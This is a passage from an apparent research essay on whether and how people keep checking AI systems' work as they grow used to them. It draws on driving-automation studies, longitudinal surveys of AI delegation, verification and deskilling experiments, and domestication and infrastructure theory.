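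A larger study could show whether these patterns persist. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project with more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The project page, dated June 2025, gives a goal and a plan but no results. The researchers intend to examine whether people switch on the automation because they plan to do something distracting or are becoming drowsy. That would address the main weakness of the earlier comparisons, and the longer observation could show whether behaviour keeps changing after the first few months.

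### What carries over to AI

The Utah control days suggest a comparison that would also be useful for AI. Suppose an accountant checks 80% of an AI system's figures in January and 60% in April. She may have become complacent about the system. But if she also checks fewer of her own figures, the more likely cause is growing familiarity with the job or the pressure of tax season. Distinguishing these explanations requires a record of how she checks her own work as well as the AI's.

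The amounts of distraction measured in drivers don't apply directly to AI use. Driving is continuous, so a driver who looks away for a few seconds can miss a hazard, whereas a finished report can still be checked later. Looking away matters more when an AI agent is doing something irreversible and the person is the only safeguard.

Drivers also face immediate physical danger, so they have a strong reason to stay alert and often find out quickly when they haven't. An error in an AI-written contract may surface months later and harm someone else. The comparison could mislead in either direction. People who look away when their own lives are at stake may be even more careless with a contract, but they may also find it easier to stay attentive, because reading two pages is less tedious than watching an empty road for an hour.

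AI users may find it harder than the Utah drivers did to choose suitable moments for automation. The drivers could see rain, traffic and roadworks, and they used automation less when conditions were difficult. AI users often have no such sign that a question is difficult for the system, since a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Experience may help people who know the subject well enough to recognise the hard cases.

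Finally, the cars in these studies monitored their drivers' attention, so the results don't show how people would behave without that monitoring. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 first-time users of Tesla's Autopilot for a month and found that the drivers learned the sequence of reminders and adapted to it. Drivers can learn to give a car the signal it requires while paying less attention to the road. AI users who click through familiar approval prompts may similarly be paying less attention to what they approve.

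## Check long studies of people using AI

Cameras have recorded how drivers supervise automation over weeks and months, but studies that follow AI users for that long seldom record how they check the AI's work. Most measure users' attitudes toward the system, how much work they delegate to it, or how well they work without it.

Users' trust in AI, their reliance on it, how often they check its work and their own skills can change in different directions. A hotel manager might come to distrust the AI system that answers guests' emails but let it answer more of them because the hotel is short of staff. She might read every reply before it goes out, or none, and after a year she might find it harder to write one herself. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust from trusting behaviour. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance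 is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise defines overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. A survey finding that users trust AI less than they used to is therefore weak evidence that they rely on it less or check it more.

### Willingness to delegate

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, surveyed a panel of Americans, most of whom used AI, six times between September 2024 and July 2025. Ehrhardt reports in *From Creepiness to Delegation* that participants rated their favourite AI system each time, including how useful and creepy it seemed and how much they trusted it. They also said whether they intended to delegate particular tasks to it.

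According to WRKdefined, a podcast network, a six-wave, ten-month study of more than 1,000 Americans found that they became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or disclose information to it. The decline was pronounced for personal tasks, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. This goes against the expectation that people rely on AI more as they get used to it. The study is very probably the IWM panel, since the number of waves, time span and sample size all match.

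However, this is a second-hand summary that doesn't give the size of the fall. Ehrhardt's conference abstract lists the research questions but not the results. In January 2026, IWM's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* still listed several of the analyses as in progress. Until the researchers publish them, it is better to treat the fall as a lead than as an established result.

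According to the podcast summary, the fall in willingness reflects calibration, meaning that people learned which tasks suit AI. The difference between personal and professional tasks fits this explanation. Someone who let a chatbot write a wedding speech and found it bland might still use it for meeting notes. But willingness could also have fallen because the novelty wore off or because friends disapproved of AI-written messages, and neither would make people better judges of what AI does well.

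A general loss of trust in AI seems a less likely explanation. Gallup found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2025, up from 2024. The figure fell to 27% in 2026, after the panel had ended. However, trusting businesses to use AI responsibly is different from being willing to let a chatbot write a letter.

About half of the panel dropped out. The draft *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports 1,007 people in the first wave and 514 in the last. Ehrhardt's analysis has only 434 in the last wave, presumably because he excluded some. The proportion of AI users stayed at 76% to 77%, so people who didn't use AI weren't especially likely to leave. But the average age rose from 38.7 to 40.4, and since the researchers recorded ages only at the start, the people who left must have been younger on average. Ehrhardt compares each person's answers with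 that person's own average, which only partly corrects for the dropouts.

The panel also relies on self-reports. IWM's *Database API Reference* lists a 1-to-5 rating of how comfortable people felt delegating different kinds of task. That rating could fall even as people delegated more. People may also not know how much they delegate. In an experiment in *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements*, 397 people wrote texts with AI and tended to underestimate how much it had contributed, especially to professional texts. The panel's stable answers about professional writing could therefore hide growing reliance on AI.

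### Managers who went in opposite directions

An average can stay the same while individuals change a great deal. If everyone in a group delegates 50% of decisions to an AI system, and then half of them move to 80% and the other half to 20%, the average is still 50%. Researchers who studied 875 store managers over time found signs that the managers were growing further apart in their willingness to delegate decisions to an AI system. Those who recognised what the AI could do became more involved with it, while others tended to reduce its role.

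The researchers used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers an unobserved state from a series of observed choices and estimates how likely people are to move between states. Here the state was a manager's willingness to delegate. The results indicated a feedback loop in which managers' judgements of the AI's performance affected how much they delegated, and delegating affected how they judged the AI next.

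Such a loop could make early impressions last. A manager who stops using the system after two bad stock forecasts won't see it improve, while one who starts with a run of good forecasts may keep delegating after conditions change. Managers who were more willing to delegate tended to perform better, but this doesn't show that delegating helped, because capable managers may also be quicker to recognise a useful tool. The result is also weak evidence about oversight, since a manager can delegate an order and still review it before it goes to the supplier.

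People may also come to agree with AI because their own initial judgments move closer to its advice. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence* reports this shift as users gained experience across six studies, each with three sessions, in which people rated companies' creditworthiness with help from an AI system that was better at the task than they were. When an initial estimate was further from the advice, people revised it by more points but moved it a smaller share of the way toward the advice. For example, a person 10 points away might move 6 points (60%), while a person 30 points away might move 12 points (40%).

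If the AI outperforms its users, this could be useful learning. It could also make people worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI underrates the risk of lending to airlines, and an analyst gradually comes to underrate it too. Her estimate will then agree with the AI's, even if she makes it independently. To catch the mistake, she would need evidence that neither she nor the AI had used, such as which airlines later failed to repay.

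### People who always check and people who never do

The most direct record of how individual users check a chatbot's answers comes from a single session. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as forests and man-eating animals. Each person saw a chatbot's answer to every question, three of which were wrong. Participants could also search the web or use other AI tools, while a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

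Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI source for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and only 54 checked some answers and not others. People were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong, but they were somewhat more likely to when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. That belief was a poor guide, because it also led them to reject correct answers.

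People who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which isn't verification. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing trust affected whether they checked. However, they measured trust after the task, so checking could have affected trust. Someone who looked up six answers and found three mistakes, for example, might have trusted chatbots less as a result. The trust questions were about chatbots in general, which reduces this problem, but asking them before the task would have been better.

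Opening ordinary websites more often wasn't associated with getting more answers right. This may be partly because, for each question, the researchers had the chatbot give the mistake that appeared most often in misleading search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. A search might expose errors more often in everyday use, but the result is another reason not to use how often people check answers as a measure of how often they catch errors.

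A single session also can't show whether these differences last. The survey took about 20 minutes on average, and someone who checked all six answers might stop checking after a month of correct ones. Some of the 63 people who never checked may have been careful when they first used a chatbot. People who used chatbots more often did trust them more (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match), but this may be because people who trust chatbots choose to use them more.

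The conditions were unusual as well. Chatbots rarely get half of a person's questions wrong, and many people abandoned the survey because it required them to install the extension. Those who stayed may have been more comfortable with technology or less worried about privacy. The experiment supports only the conclusion that checking depended more on the person than on the question during one short task. If that is also true over months, average checking in mature use will depend more on who is using AI than on how hard their questions are.

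### Studies with several waves that don't track checking

Some studies survey the same people more than once but ask different questions each time. *When AI works, employees worry* surveyed 742 employees who used AI about how much they depended on delegating work to it. Seven weeks later, a second survey measured their vigilance towards the AI's work, and 642 people completed both. This design can show whether people who depended more on AI at the start reported more vigilance later, but not whether anyone's vigilance changed, because it was measured only once.

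*Not all cognitive offloading is equal* has the same limitation. It surveyed people three times, two weeks apart, first about how they handed mental work to AI, then about motivation and similar factors, and finally about outcomes such as independent judgement. Leaving time between a possible cause and its possible effect is a reasonable way to study their connection. But someone looking for evidence of growing complacency could easily take "three-wave" to mean that the researchers measured judgement three times.

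Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, asked students and staff at a German university the same questions more than once over about six months. They also set problems with known answers and asked people how sure they were of the answers. On the hardest kind of problem, confidence exceeded accuracy (48%) by about 35 percentage points. People were less sure that they could prove an answer correct than that it was correct, which suggests they partly recognised how hard the answers were to verify.

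The paper's accuracy figures, which fall from 95% to 48%, compare easier problems with harder ones, so they don't show that people became less accurate over the six months. Changes between the waves are also hard to interpret, because the waves had 21, 36 and 23 people, and some joined after the start. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people to 22 of 23, but part of that increase could come from who answered each time. The researchers ran no statistical tests of the differences.

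None of these studies measures how the share of an AI system's errors that people catch changes as they keep using it. Anthropic's tenure data cover approvals and interruptions, and the study of 400 people reviewing AI agents' code counts approvals and comments. The programming experiment with hidden defects did measure detection, but it compared people with different amounts of experience rather than following the same people over time.

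### Skill and verification

People often need skill to verify an AI system's work. Suppose an editor reads half of the translations an AI system produces and notices 80% of the errors in the ones she reads, so she catches 40% of all errors. If her knowledge of the foreign language fades until she notices only 50% of the errors in the ones she reads, she will catch 25% of all errors, although she reads just as much. She would have to read 80% of the translations to catch 40% again.

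But people can also verify work without having the skill themselves. The editor, for example, could send difficult passages to a native speaker. Having the skill also doesn't guarantee that people check, since a colleague with perfect command of the language might approve everything unread. A study that finds a loss of skill is therefore a reason to worry about one way of checking, but we would still need to know how often people check and what other help they have.

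*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people recognised fake news with and without a chatbot. Participants attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items (headlines with pictures) were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

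Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. When people then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. The fall came almost entirely from fake items that people took to be real, while accuracy on real items stayed about the same. Participants seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, because if they had just become readier to call everything real, their accuracy on real items should have risen.

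That loss may have been temporary. People also judged items alone at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot. Their accuracy on these items was 6.8 points lower in week four than at the start of the study. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no decline. Rani and colleagues suggest that people became dependent on the chatbot during a session, or tired, and partly recovered before the next one. The score from the start of a session is more relevant to someone judging a headline the following week.

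The study had no comparison group that attended the sessions without using AI. Such a group might also have got worse at the final task as the novelty wore off and the sessions became a chore. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. The people who found the sessions most tedious may have dropped out, so the measured decline could be smaller than it would have been if everyone had stayed.

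Participants also had almost no chance to catch the chatbot in a mistake, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. When people's first judgement was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations, which was the right response to this chatbot. The study can't show whether they would have resisted a chatbot that was confidently wrong, or whether four weeks of good advice would have made them less likely to do so.

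An exploratory analysis suggests that the style of help may matter. Participants tended to do better on fake items before using AI if their chatbot conversations included guiding questions, and worse if the chatbot gave away the answer at the start. But the analysis covered 21 features of the conversations, so some would probably have correlated with accuracy by chance. The chatbot may also have behaved differently with people who were already good at the task.

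### Endoscopists without their AI

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors' skill in real colonoscopies. A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the bowel, done partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with the AI and some without it, depending on the date.

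In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the next three months, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to find adenomas by themselves.

Critics have noted that the comparison was observational and that the doctors' workload also changed. The analysis covers 795 examinations before the centres introduced AI and 1,382 afterwards, with and without it. Doctors who did more examinations in the same time may have been more tired or hurried. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the original rate without it. Unless the AI was making doctors worse even as it helped them, something else had probably changed too, such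 as the workload or the patients. A comparison with similar centres that didn't introduce AI over the same months would have helped to separate these explanations.

Even if AI did reduce the doctors' skill, the study doesn't measure how well they check the AI's output. To do that, researchers would need to know which growths the AI failed to highlight and how many of them doctors noticed anyway. A doctor who becomes less observant when working alone may also become worse at spotting those growths. But a doctor who searches carefully outside the AI's highlights might still do poorly without them because she had organised her search around them.

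### Where the results conflict

These studies differ so much that counting how many found more reliance and how many found less would be misleading. The four in the table followed people or their work for at least a month.

| Study | Length | Sample | AI system | What researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US panel (IWM) | Ten months | 1,007 people at the start, 514 at the end | Each person's favourite, which could change | Survey answers |
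| News judgements (Rani and colleagues) | Four weeks | 105 people recruited, 67 analysed | One chatbot based on GPT-4o | Right and wrong judgements |
| University study (Hümmer and colleagues) | About six months | 21, 36 and 23 people, some of them new | Tools people already used, mainly ChatGPT | Survey answers and test problems |
| Endoscopists (Budzyń and colleagues) | Six months, half of them before the AI | 19 doctors at four centres | A tool that highlights growths | Adenomas found |

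The panel has the most people and the longest period, but it doesn't record behaviour, and the AI systems people rated were improving throughout. A fall in someone's willingness to delegate would be more striking if the system had improved. But if the fall came after a company changed its chatbot's manner in a way people disliked, it might have little to do with their growing experience with AI. The news study used one chatbot and recorded actual judgements, so it is better evidence of a change in performance, though only over a month and for one narrow task.

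The evidence conflicts most on personal tasks. The panel's members reportedly became less willing to delegate these, but messages unrelated to work made up a growing share of ChatGPT use in Chatterji and colleagues' data, which end in the same month as the panel. This may be partly because the two measure different things. Someone who asks a chatbot how to comfort a grieving friend is using it for a personal matter, but isn't delegating the condolence letter to it. New users could also have sent many of the extra messages, whereas the panel added nobody after the first wave.

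Self-reports can also miss changes that show up in records of behaviour. In an experiment with 40 software developers, a measure based on how much of the work they handed to AI was 43% higher under time pressure. Neither the developers' own ratings nor simple counts of AI use showed the difference. The panel could have missed a similar change among people whose jobs had become busier.

The results for the store managers and the credit raters contradict the panel less directly than they might seem to. Both groups made business decisions, where the panel found no clear fall either, and the credit raters' AI was better at the job than they were. A personal letter has no correct answer, so an AI's accuracy is a weaker reason to delegate writing one.

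Differences in measurement less easily explain why the two studies of skill found different results, because both tested people working without AI. The endoscopists' detection rate fell across whole examinations over three months, while the news participants did clearly worse only immediately after using the chatbot. This could be because the endoscopists used AI repeatedly in their daily work, while the news participants had three sessions of about 40 minutes. If so, the news study was too short to find a lasting loss of skill. But the endoscopists' heavier workload could also explain the difference, without any lasting loss of skill.

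## Ask what routines and rules form around the tool

The studies so far mostly treat checking as something a person does alone, but people who share a tool also share the checking. When a couple's AI assistant books a restaurant, each partner may not check the booking because they assume the other did. Domestication theory, which grew out of British research on television and consumption, explains how people reach such arrangements and why they change.

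### The moral economy of the household

Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (1992), in *Consuming Technologies*, describe the household as a "moral economy". It is an economy because its members earn, buy and share things, and a moral one because they do so according to values shaped by the family's history, beliefs and circumstances. Families that buy the same television each decide who may watch what, and they face similar questions about the cost of telephone calls and unwelcome callers.

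A rule that somebody must read the AI system's messages before they go out is much like a rule about who may use the phone, though Silverstone and colleagues weren't writing about checking a machine's work. They also observed that families often changed how they used a home computer more than the computer changed their routines. If AI is similar, a family that was careful before may stay careful.

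*Roger Silverstone's legacies* (Haddon, 2007) explains four overlapping processes in how people adopt a technology at home. Appropriation is how people manage the technology's entry into the home, and objectification is where they put it. Incorporation is how they fit it into their routines, and conversion is how they display it to others and what they communicate about themselves by doing so.

### One assistant in one family

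A family's AI assistant might read emails from the children's school and fill in a shared calendar. To check an entry, someone would have to compare it with the original email.

During appropriation, the father agrees to try the assistant only if the family keeps the paper calendar for a month. Every evening, the parents compare the assistant's calendar with the paper one and catch nearly every mistake. A study done that month would greatly overstate how much they check after the paper calendar comes down. Another family gets the same assistant in a phone update. They don't argue about whether to trust it, so no one proposes a trial.

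Objectification affects who can check the calendar for mistakes. The family keeps it on a tablet in the kitchen, where everyone sees it, but the school's emails go only to the mother's phone. Their daughter may suspect that a rehearsal is on the wrong day, but only her mother can check the email. If the emails went to a shared account, the family might catch more mistakes without anyone becoming more careful.

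Incorporation gives checking a regular time. The parents go through the coming week's entries after dinner on Sunday, so they can catch a mistake without first suspecting one. They stop checking when football practice moves to Sunday evening. They trust the assistant no more than before, but a researcher who saw only the calendar's records might conclude that they had grown complacent.

Conversion influences whether it is acceptable to skip the check. The father tells other parents that he no longer reads school emails, and they are impressed. After that, going through the emails might seem fussy. But if the daughter misses an exam and the school won't accept "the assistant got it wrong" as an excuse, the family may start telling the story as a warning to always check.

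*From Tutor to Confidant* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same four processes to students using ChatGPT. Because a chatbot takes up no physical space, objectification becomes learning how to talk to it and collecting useful prompts. Incorporation means fitting it into homework and exam preparation, and conversion includes dealing with university rules on acceptable use.

### When the tool becomes infrastructure

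A tool can become so ordinary that people stop thinking of it as a tool. Star and Ruhleder studied this problem in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996) through the Worm Community System, software for about 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny worm. Their earlier paper on the project, *Steps Towards an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1994), reports that most of the biologists they interviewed liked the system but hadn't signed on. Many used simpler internet tools instead.

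The system ran best on workstations that many biologists didn't know how to use. One laboratory had it on a machine belonging to plant researchers upstairs, and could use it only in the evenings and at weekends. Early praise for the software was a poor guide to its later use because that use depended so much on local conditions, such as access to a workstation and knowing how to operate it.

Star and Ruhleder argue that something is infrastructure only in relation to the people who use it. A cook relies on the water supply to make dinner, while a plumber works on the water supply itself. Similarly, an AI feature in an email program could be background for the person answering customers, while the engineer who maintains it studies it directly. Surveying the engineer would reveal little about how the person answering customers checks the replies.

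People learn what to take for granted by joining a group. Suppose a letting agency's email program drafts replies to tenants. A new employee learns from her colleagues which drafts they read and which they just send. If they send most of them unread, she may do the same from her first week, without ever being wary of the program. Or she might ask why nobody reads them, since newcomers notice things that members no longer see. Either way, how much she checks depends on when she joined the agency, not just on how long she has used AI.

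Infrastructure also inherits the strengths and limits of what was there before. Star and Ruhleder's example is optical fibre laid along old railway lines. At the letting agency, a manager has always signed letters about rent arrears, which was manageable when colleagues wrote five a day. With AI drafting a hundred a day, she may keep signing them but stop reading them. Inherited checks can also work well. If a second person at a pharmacy compares every label with the prescription, that person could catch an AI system's mistake without knowing the pharmacy used AI.

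Finally, people notice infrastructure when it breaks, for example when a server goes down or a bridge washes out. They will notice if the email program stops producing drafts, but a draft that states the wrong rent looks like any other, so someone has to check for the error. Without such checks, an AI system could seem completely dependable to its users while making mistakes every day.

But not all infrastructure is hidden. *Internet-human infrastructures* (2020) describes StreetNet, a computer network in Havana that thousands of volunteers maintain, with cables strung visibly between homes. Designers could also keep AI visible, for instance by labelling every sentence it writes, although people may stop noticing the labels, as they do with warnings.

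### Checking when people don't know AI is there

People can't decide to check AI output more carefully than other work if they don't know which output came from AI. The effect on the catch rate is

catch rate = d × [a × v + (1 − a) × u]

where a is the share of AI outputs that a person recognises as AI, v is the share of those that she checks, u is the share she checks of the outputs she doesn't recognise, and d is the share of errors she finds when she checks. This assumes that errors are equally common, and equally easy to find, in both kinds of output.

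Suppose an employee at the letting agency initially uses AI only through a chatbot, so she recognises all of its work. She checks half of it and finds 80% of the errors in what she checks, so she catches 40% of the AI's errors. Later, AI also writes summaries and notes in the agency's other software. She now recognises only 30% of its outputs and still checks half of those, but she assumes colleagues wrote the rest and checks only 10% of them. She now catches about 18% of the AI's errors, because 0.8 × (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.176.

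If a survey asked how often she checked AI's work, she would truthfully answer "half the time" in both periods. The survey would show no change, even though the share of errors she caught had fallen by more than half.

The result reverses if she normally checks her colleagues' work carefully. If she checks 90% of what she believes they wrote, her catch rate rises to about 62%. So to predict what happens when AI becomes less visible, we need to know how people check ordinary work. Many Americans who don't use chatbots already read AI summaries above their search results, so how they check AI may depend largely on how they have always checked search results.

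### Students who questioned answers

Ammari and colleagues collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 students at one American university. The histories contained 10,536 messages, including ChatGPT's replies, from December 2022 to January 2024. Use fell during holidays, which suggests that ChatGPT had become part of the students' academic routine.

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, identify five ways students used ChatGPT. Quick requests for answers or text were by far the most common and usually ended within a turn or two. Students also treated ChatGPT as a companion, corrected its mistakes and used it to test their own understanding. The rarest use was trust calibration, in which students questioned how far to believe an answer. It appeared in the records of only seven of the 36 students.

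The other 29 students may have checked answers outside ChatGPT, for example in a textbook. Some messages that count as trust calibration aren't verification, such as the six in which students wrote "are you sure". Students could check code by running it, and in other subjects they often judged whether an answer sounded right given what they already knew.

Students who corrected ChatGPT's mistakes seldom went on to doubt its reliability in general. One worked through a chemical engineering problem with it for ten turns, noticed that it had left out the density, and supplied the right equation. No one asked whether it could browse the web or whether it stored what they typed. Someone who knows a subject well can catch errors without knowing such things about the tool, but knowing them would help her decide which answers to check first.

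Some conversations ended in ways that are hard to interpret. In one, ChatGPT recommended a novel that didn't exist and gave it a plot and a publication date. The student asked where to find it, received a vague answer, asked one unrelated question and left. Ammari and colleagues see such exits as a sign that students had come to trust ChatGPT less. That is plausible, but this student may still have believed ChatGPT and gone to a bookshop to look for the novel.

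The records cover a whole year of study, but they end only 14 months after ChatGPT's release, so they describe early use. Ammari and colleagues leave the question of how these kinds of use settle over longer periods to future research. The students also had to export their histories themselves, so the sample may lean toward keener users.

### Early play on Reddit

Heuser and Vulpius (2026), in *‘Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again’*, observed two Reddit forums, one for ChatGPT and one for the image generator Midjourney, during the first wave of public interest in generative AI. They found that early users got to know the systems together, largely through play. These users tried to get past the systems' rules, asked the systems to play roles and posed hypothetical scenarios.

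Playing with AI could make people better at checking its answers. If someone posts an absurd answer on a forum as a joke, thousands of readers can learn about a weakness without relying on that answer. Heuser and Vulpius suggest that this playful culture could influence how other people adopt AI. But people who first meet AI in their employer's software may never visit such a forum. Even the 36 students, who used ChatGPT in its first year or so, tried to get past its rules in only two of 1,631 conversations.

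### Ordinary in one use and new in another

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) followed the ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to sort 137,154 posts by topic and tracked how common each topic was over time. They conclude that ChatGPT became a normal consumer product, a process they call domestication. For example, posts about basic use and the future of AI became less common, while posts about advanced use became more common.

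Requests for help changed in a similar way. In January 2023, users asked for guidance or how to use ChatGPT in 61% of these requests, compared with 26% in November 2025. Complaints that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32% of requests. Dai and colleagues think users had moved from open questions to firm expectations.

That explains only part of the change. The first group fell by 35 percentage points, but complaints rose by only 15. Requests that fitted none of the categories also rose by 15, and requests about images accounted for most of the rest. About half of each day's posts came from people posting for the first time, so the forum doesn't show how individual people changed. Beginners in 2025 may have had just as many questions but asked ChatGPT instead of the forum.

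We also can't learn much from the posts about how often people check ChatGPT's answers. Dai and colleagues point out that people post about what seems worth posting. Someone who checks every answer out of habit has no more reason to post about it than someone who never checks. A decline in posts about programming could mean that using ChatGPT for it had become routine, or that programmers had moved to a specialist forum.

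While other uses were becoming ordinary, posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The rise began around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, 27% of posts were complaints about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least three in ten of these complaints involved emotional use, which made up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' data.

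People can be experienced with a product but new to a particular use of it. Suppose a woman has asked ChatGPT for recipes for two years and now asks it about her panic attacks for the first time. A study that measured tenure by sign-up date would count her as experienced. She may have learned to spot a recipe with too much salt, but that won't help her recognise bad advice about panic. Two years of good recipes might even make her trust that advice too much.

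Product changes can also unsettle established routines. In 2023, updates to Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner, significantly changed how it responded. *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots* uses Reddit posts to study how users came to terms with the changes, and calls their strategies "re-domestication". The paper describes Replika as only "quasi-domesticated", because users repeatedly have to find new ways to fit it into their lives.

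An update could likewise lead people to start checking an AI system again, but only if they notice it. Replika's users could hardly miss a change in their companion's manner. But if an update made a tax assistant slightly worse at one kind of deduction, its users would probably keep relying on it without checking.

### What the theory can't predict

Domestication theory explains well why two families with the same assistant may check it differently, and why a settled arrangement can break down. But we can't use it to estimate what share of families will drop their Sunday check, or whether they will do so after three months or three years.

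Domestication theory also fits opposite outcomes. If the family keeps checking every Sunday, that counts as incorporation, and so does stopping because they now take the calendar for granted. An observation supports a theory only if it was more likely under that theory than under the alternatives, so neither outcome would be evidence for or against domestication theory.

Some of this flexibility comes from stretching the theory to fit new technologies. Objectification used to mean where people put the television, and for chatbots it now includes people's stock of prompts. *Framework Domestication of AI Tools in the Everyday Lives of Croatian Citizens* (Mravunac, Žagi and Petrović, 2026) supplements the theory with two others because researchers originally developed it for television. A television can show a false report, but families didn't usually give it tasks such as filling in a calendar,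 so the theory had little need to explain how people catch mistakes.

Mravunac and colleagues found that 54.5% of Croatians used AI tools. Non-users mainly cited lack of knowledge, lack of interest and distrust, and the researchers conclude that domestication often breaks down at appropriation. But calling this a breakdown assumes that adoption was the proper outcome, when someone who distrusts AI and decides against it may have completed the process.

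The theory's original evidence was also limited. The first British project produced 20 case studies of nuclear families, most of which never became widely available. Haddon (2016), in *Análisis de la domesticación y estudio sobre el uso*, notes that many of the earliest and most cited discussions concerned the period around acquiring a technology. These discussions may therefore mislead anyone who uses them to predict mature use. Later studies looked at longer periods, including how people's relationship to technology changed when they retired.

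Defenders of the theory can reply that it was never meant to produce rates. Haddon describes it as a way to alert researchers to questions they might otherwise miss, such as why people limit their own use of a technology. Its methods are mainly qualitative because it concerns what technologies mean to people, though some researchers have combined it with surveys. Others have applied it to workplaces under the name "professional domestication", so it is no longer limited to the home.

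I think this is a good defence of the theory as a source of questions. It also means that the theory isn't evidence that checking will decline, or that it will survive.

Haddon reports that domestication researchers expect new uses to build on existing practices. This general claim could be tested. If it is right, people would check an AI system roughly as they checked whatever it replaced. A family that always confirmed dates with the school would keep doing so, and one that never did wouldn't start. If many families that used to confirm dates stopped as soon as they got an AI assistant, that would count against the claim.

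### Questions an evaluator can answer by observation

*Living with technology* (2018) turns the theory into practical questions. For example, it applies the concept of conversion to a grocery-ordering system by asking whether people want others to see them as online shoppers. The questions below apply the theory to checking in the same way, and add two that come from thinking of AI as infrastructure.

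| Question | What to observe | What could change later |
|---|---|---|
| How did the tool arrive? | Whether people chose it, their employer required it or it came with an update | Later users may never have tested it |
| Who is able to check? | Who has access to the original source, and who opens it | That person may leave or lose access |
| When does checking happen? | Which event prompts it, and whether it survives a busy week | The event may move or disappear |
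| What happens to someone who skips it? | How others react, and whom they blame after a mistake | Skipping may become normal, or a serious mistake may make it unacceptable |
| Do people know where AI is at work? | Whether they can point out its output on their own screens | AI may spread to products where they don't expect it |
| Which check came with the old way of working? | Who used to read the work, and whether they still do | People who remember the old check may leave |

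An evaluator should watch people work as well as interview them. If conversion is partly about how people present themselves, a team may tell visitors "we always check" even when it doesn't. At the letting agency, an evaluator could sit beside the manager while she signs the arrears letters and note whether she opens each tenant's account first.

The first weeks are a good time to ask about rules, because people are still arguing about them. Silverstone and colleagues observed that a household's values become more visible when a new technology challenges them. A year later, staff at the agency may struggle to explain why they read some drafts and not others, since the person who made the rule may have left.

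The answers can also distinguish between agencies with the same catch rate. Suppose two agencies each catch 70% of the errors in their AI-drafted letters. In one, a suspicious employee reads every letter in her spare time. In the other, the software won't release a letter until someone has entered the rent from the signed lease. If the employee leaves, the first agency may lose most of its checking within a week. The second should keep its check when any employee leaves, although staff may eventually start copying the rent from the draft instead of opening the lease.

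## Choose earlier technologies for comparison

People often predict how the use of AI will mature by pointing to an earlier technology. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors will still check AI-written summaries of patients' records in five years. One manager expects them to stop, having read about a cruise ship that ran aground while its officers trusted satellite navigation. Another, who used to work for an airline, replies that pilots have relied on autopilots for decades while flying became safer. Both are right about the history, but each chose a technology whose outcome they already knew.

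### Five questions to ask before looking at the outcome

The managers could instead list technologies that people relied on in a similar way, and agree which ones to compare before looking up what happened to them. They can judge similarity by asking whether and how soon users notice errors, who bears the resulting losses, how often the product changes and who else checks for errors.

Users notice some errors without trying, but a patient summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy looks as complete as one that includes it. Quick feedback helps people learn when to check. If a pharmacist tells the doctor about the allergy ten minutes later, the doctor may read the next summary more carefully. A doctor who never learns of the omission has no reason to do so.

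People have less reason to check when someone else bears the loss, as the patient does here. If the product changes often, what users have learned about its weak points may go out of date. A doctor's lapse does less harm if the pharmacist always looks at the original record.

| Question | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Can users see errors? | Often not, because a wrong answer can read as well as a right one | Some, such as code that fails to run, but not a wrong figure in a file nobody opens |
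| How soon do users find out? | After minutes, months or never | After minutes, months or never, and sometimes when it is too late to undo the action |
| Who bears the loss? | The user in private life, often a client or employer at work | Often a client or employer |
| How often does the product change? | Every few weeks or months | Every few weeks or months, sometimes including the default settings |
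| Who else checks? | Usually nobody in private life | Tests and colleagues in many software teams, often nobody elsewhere |

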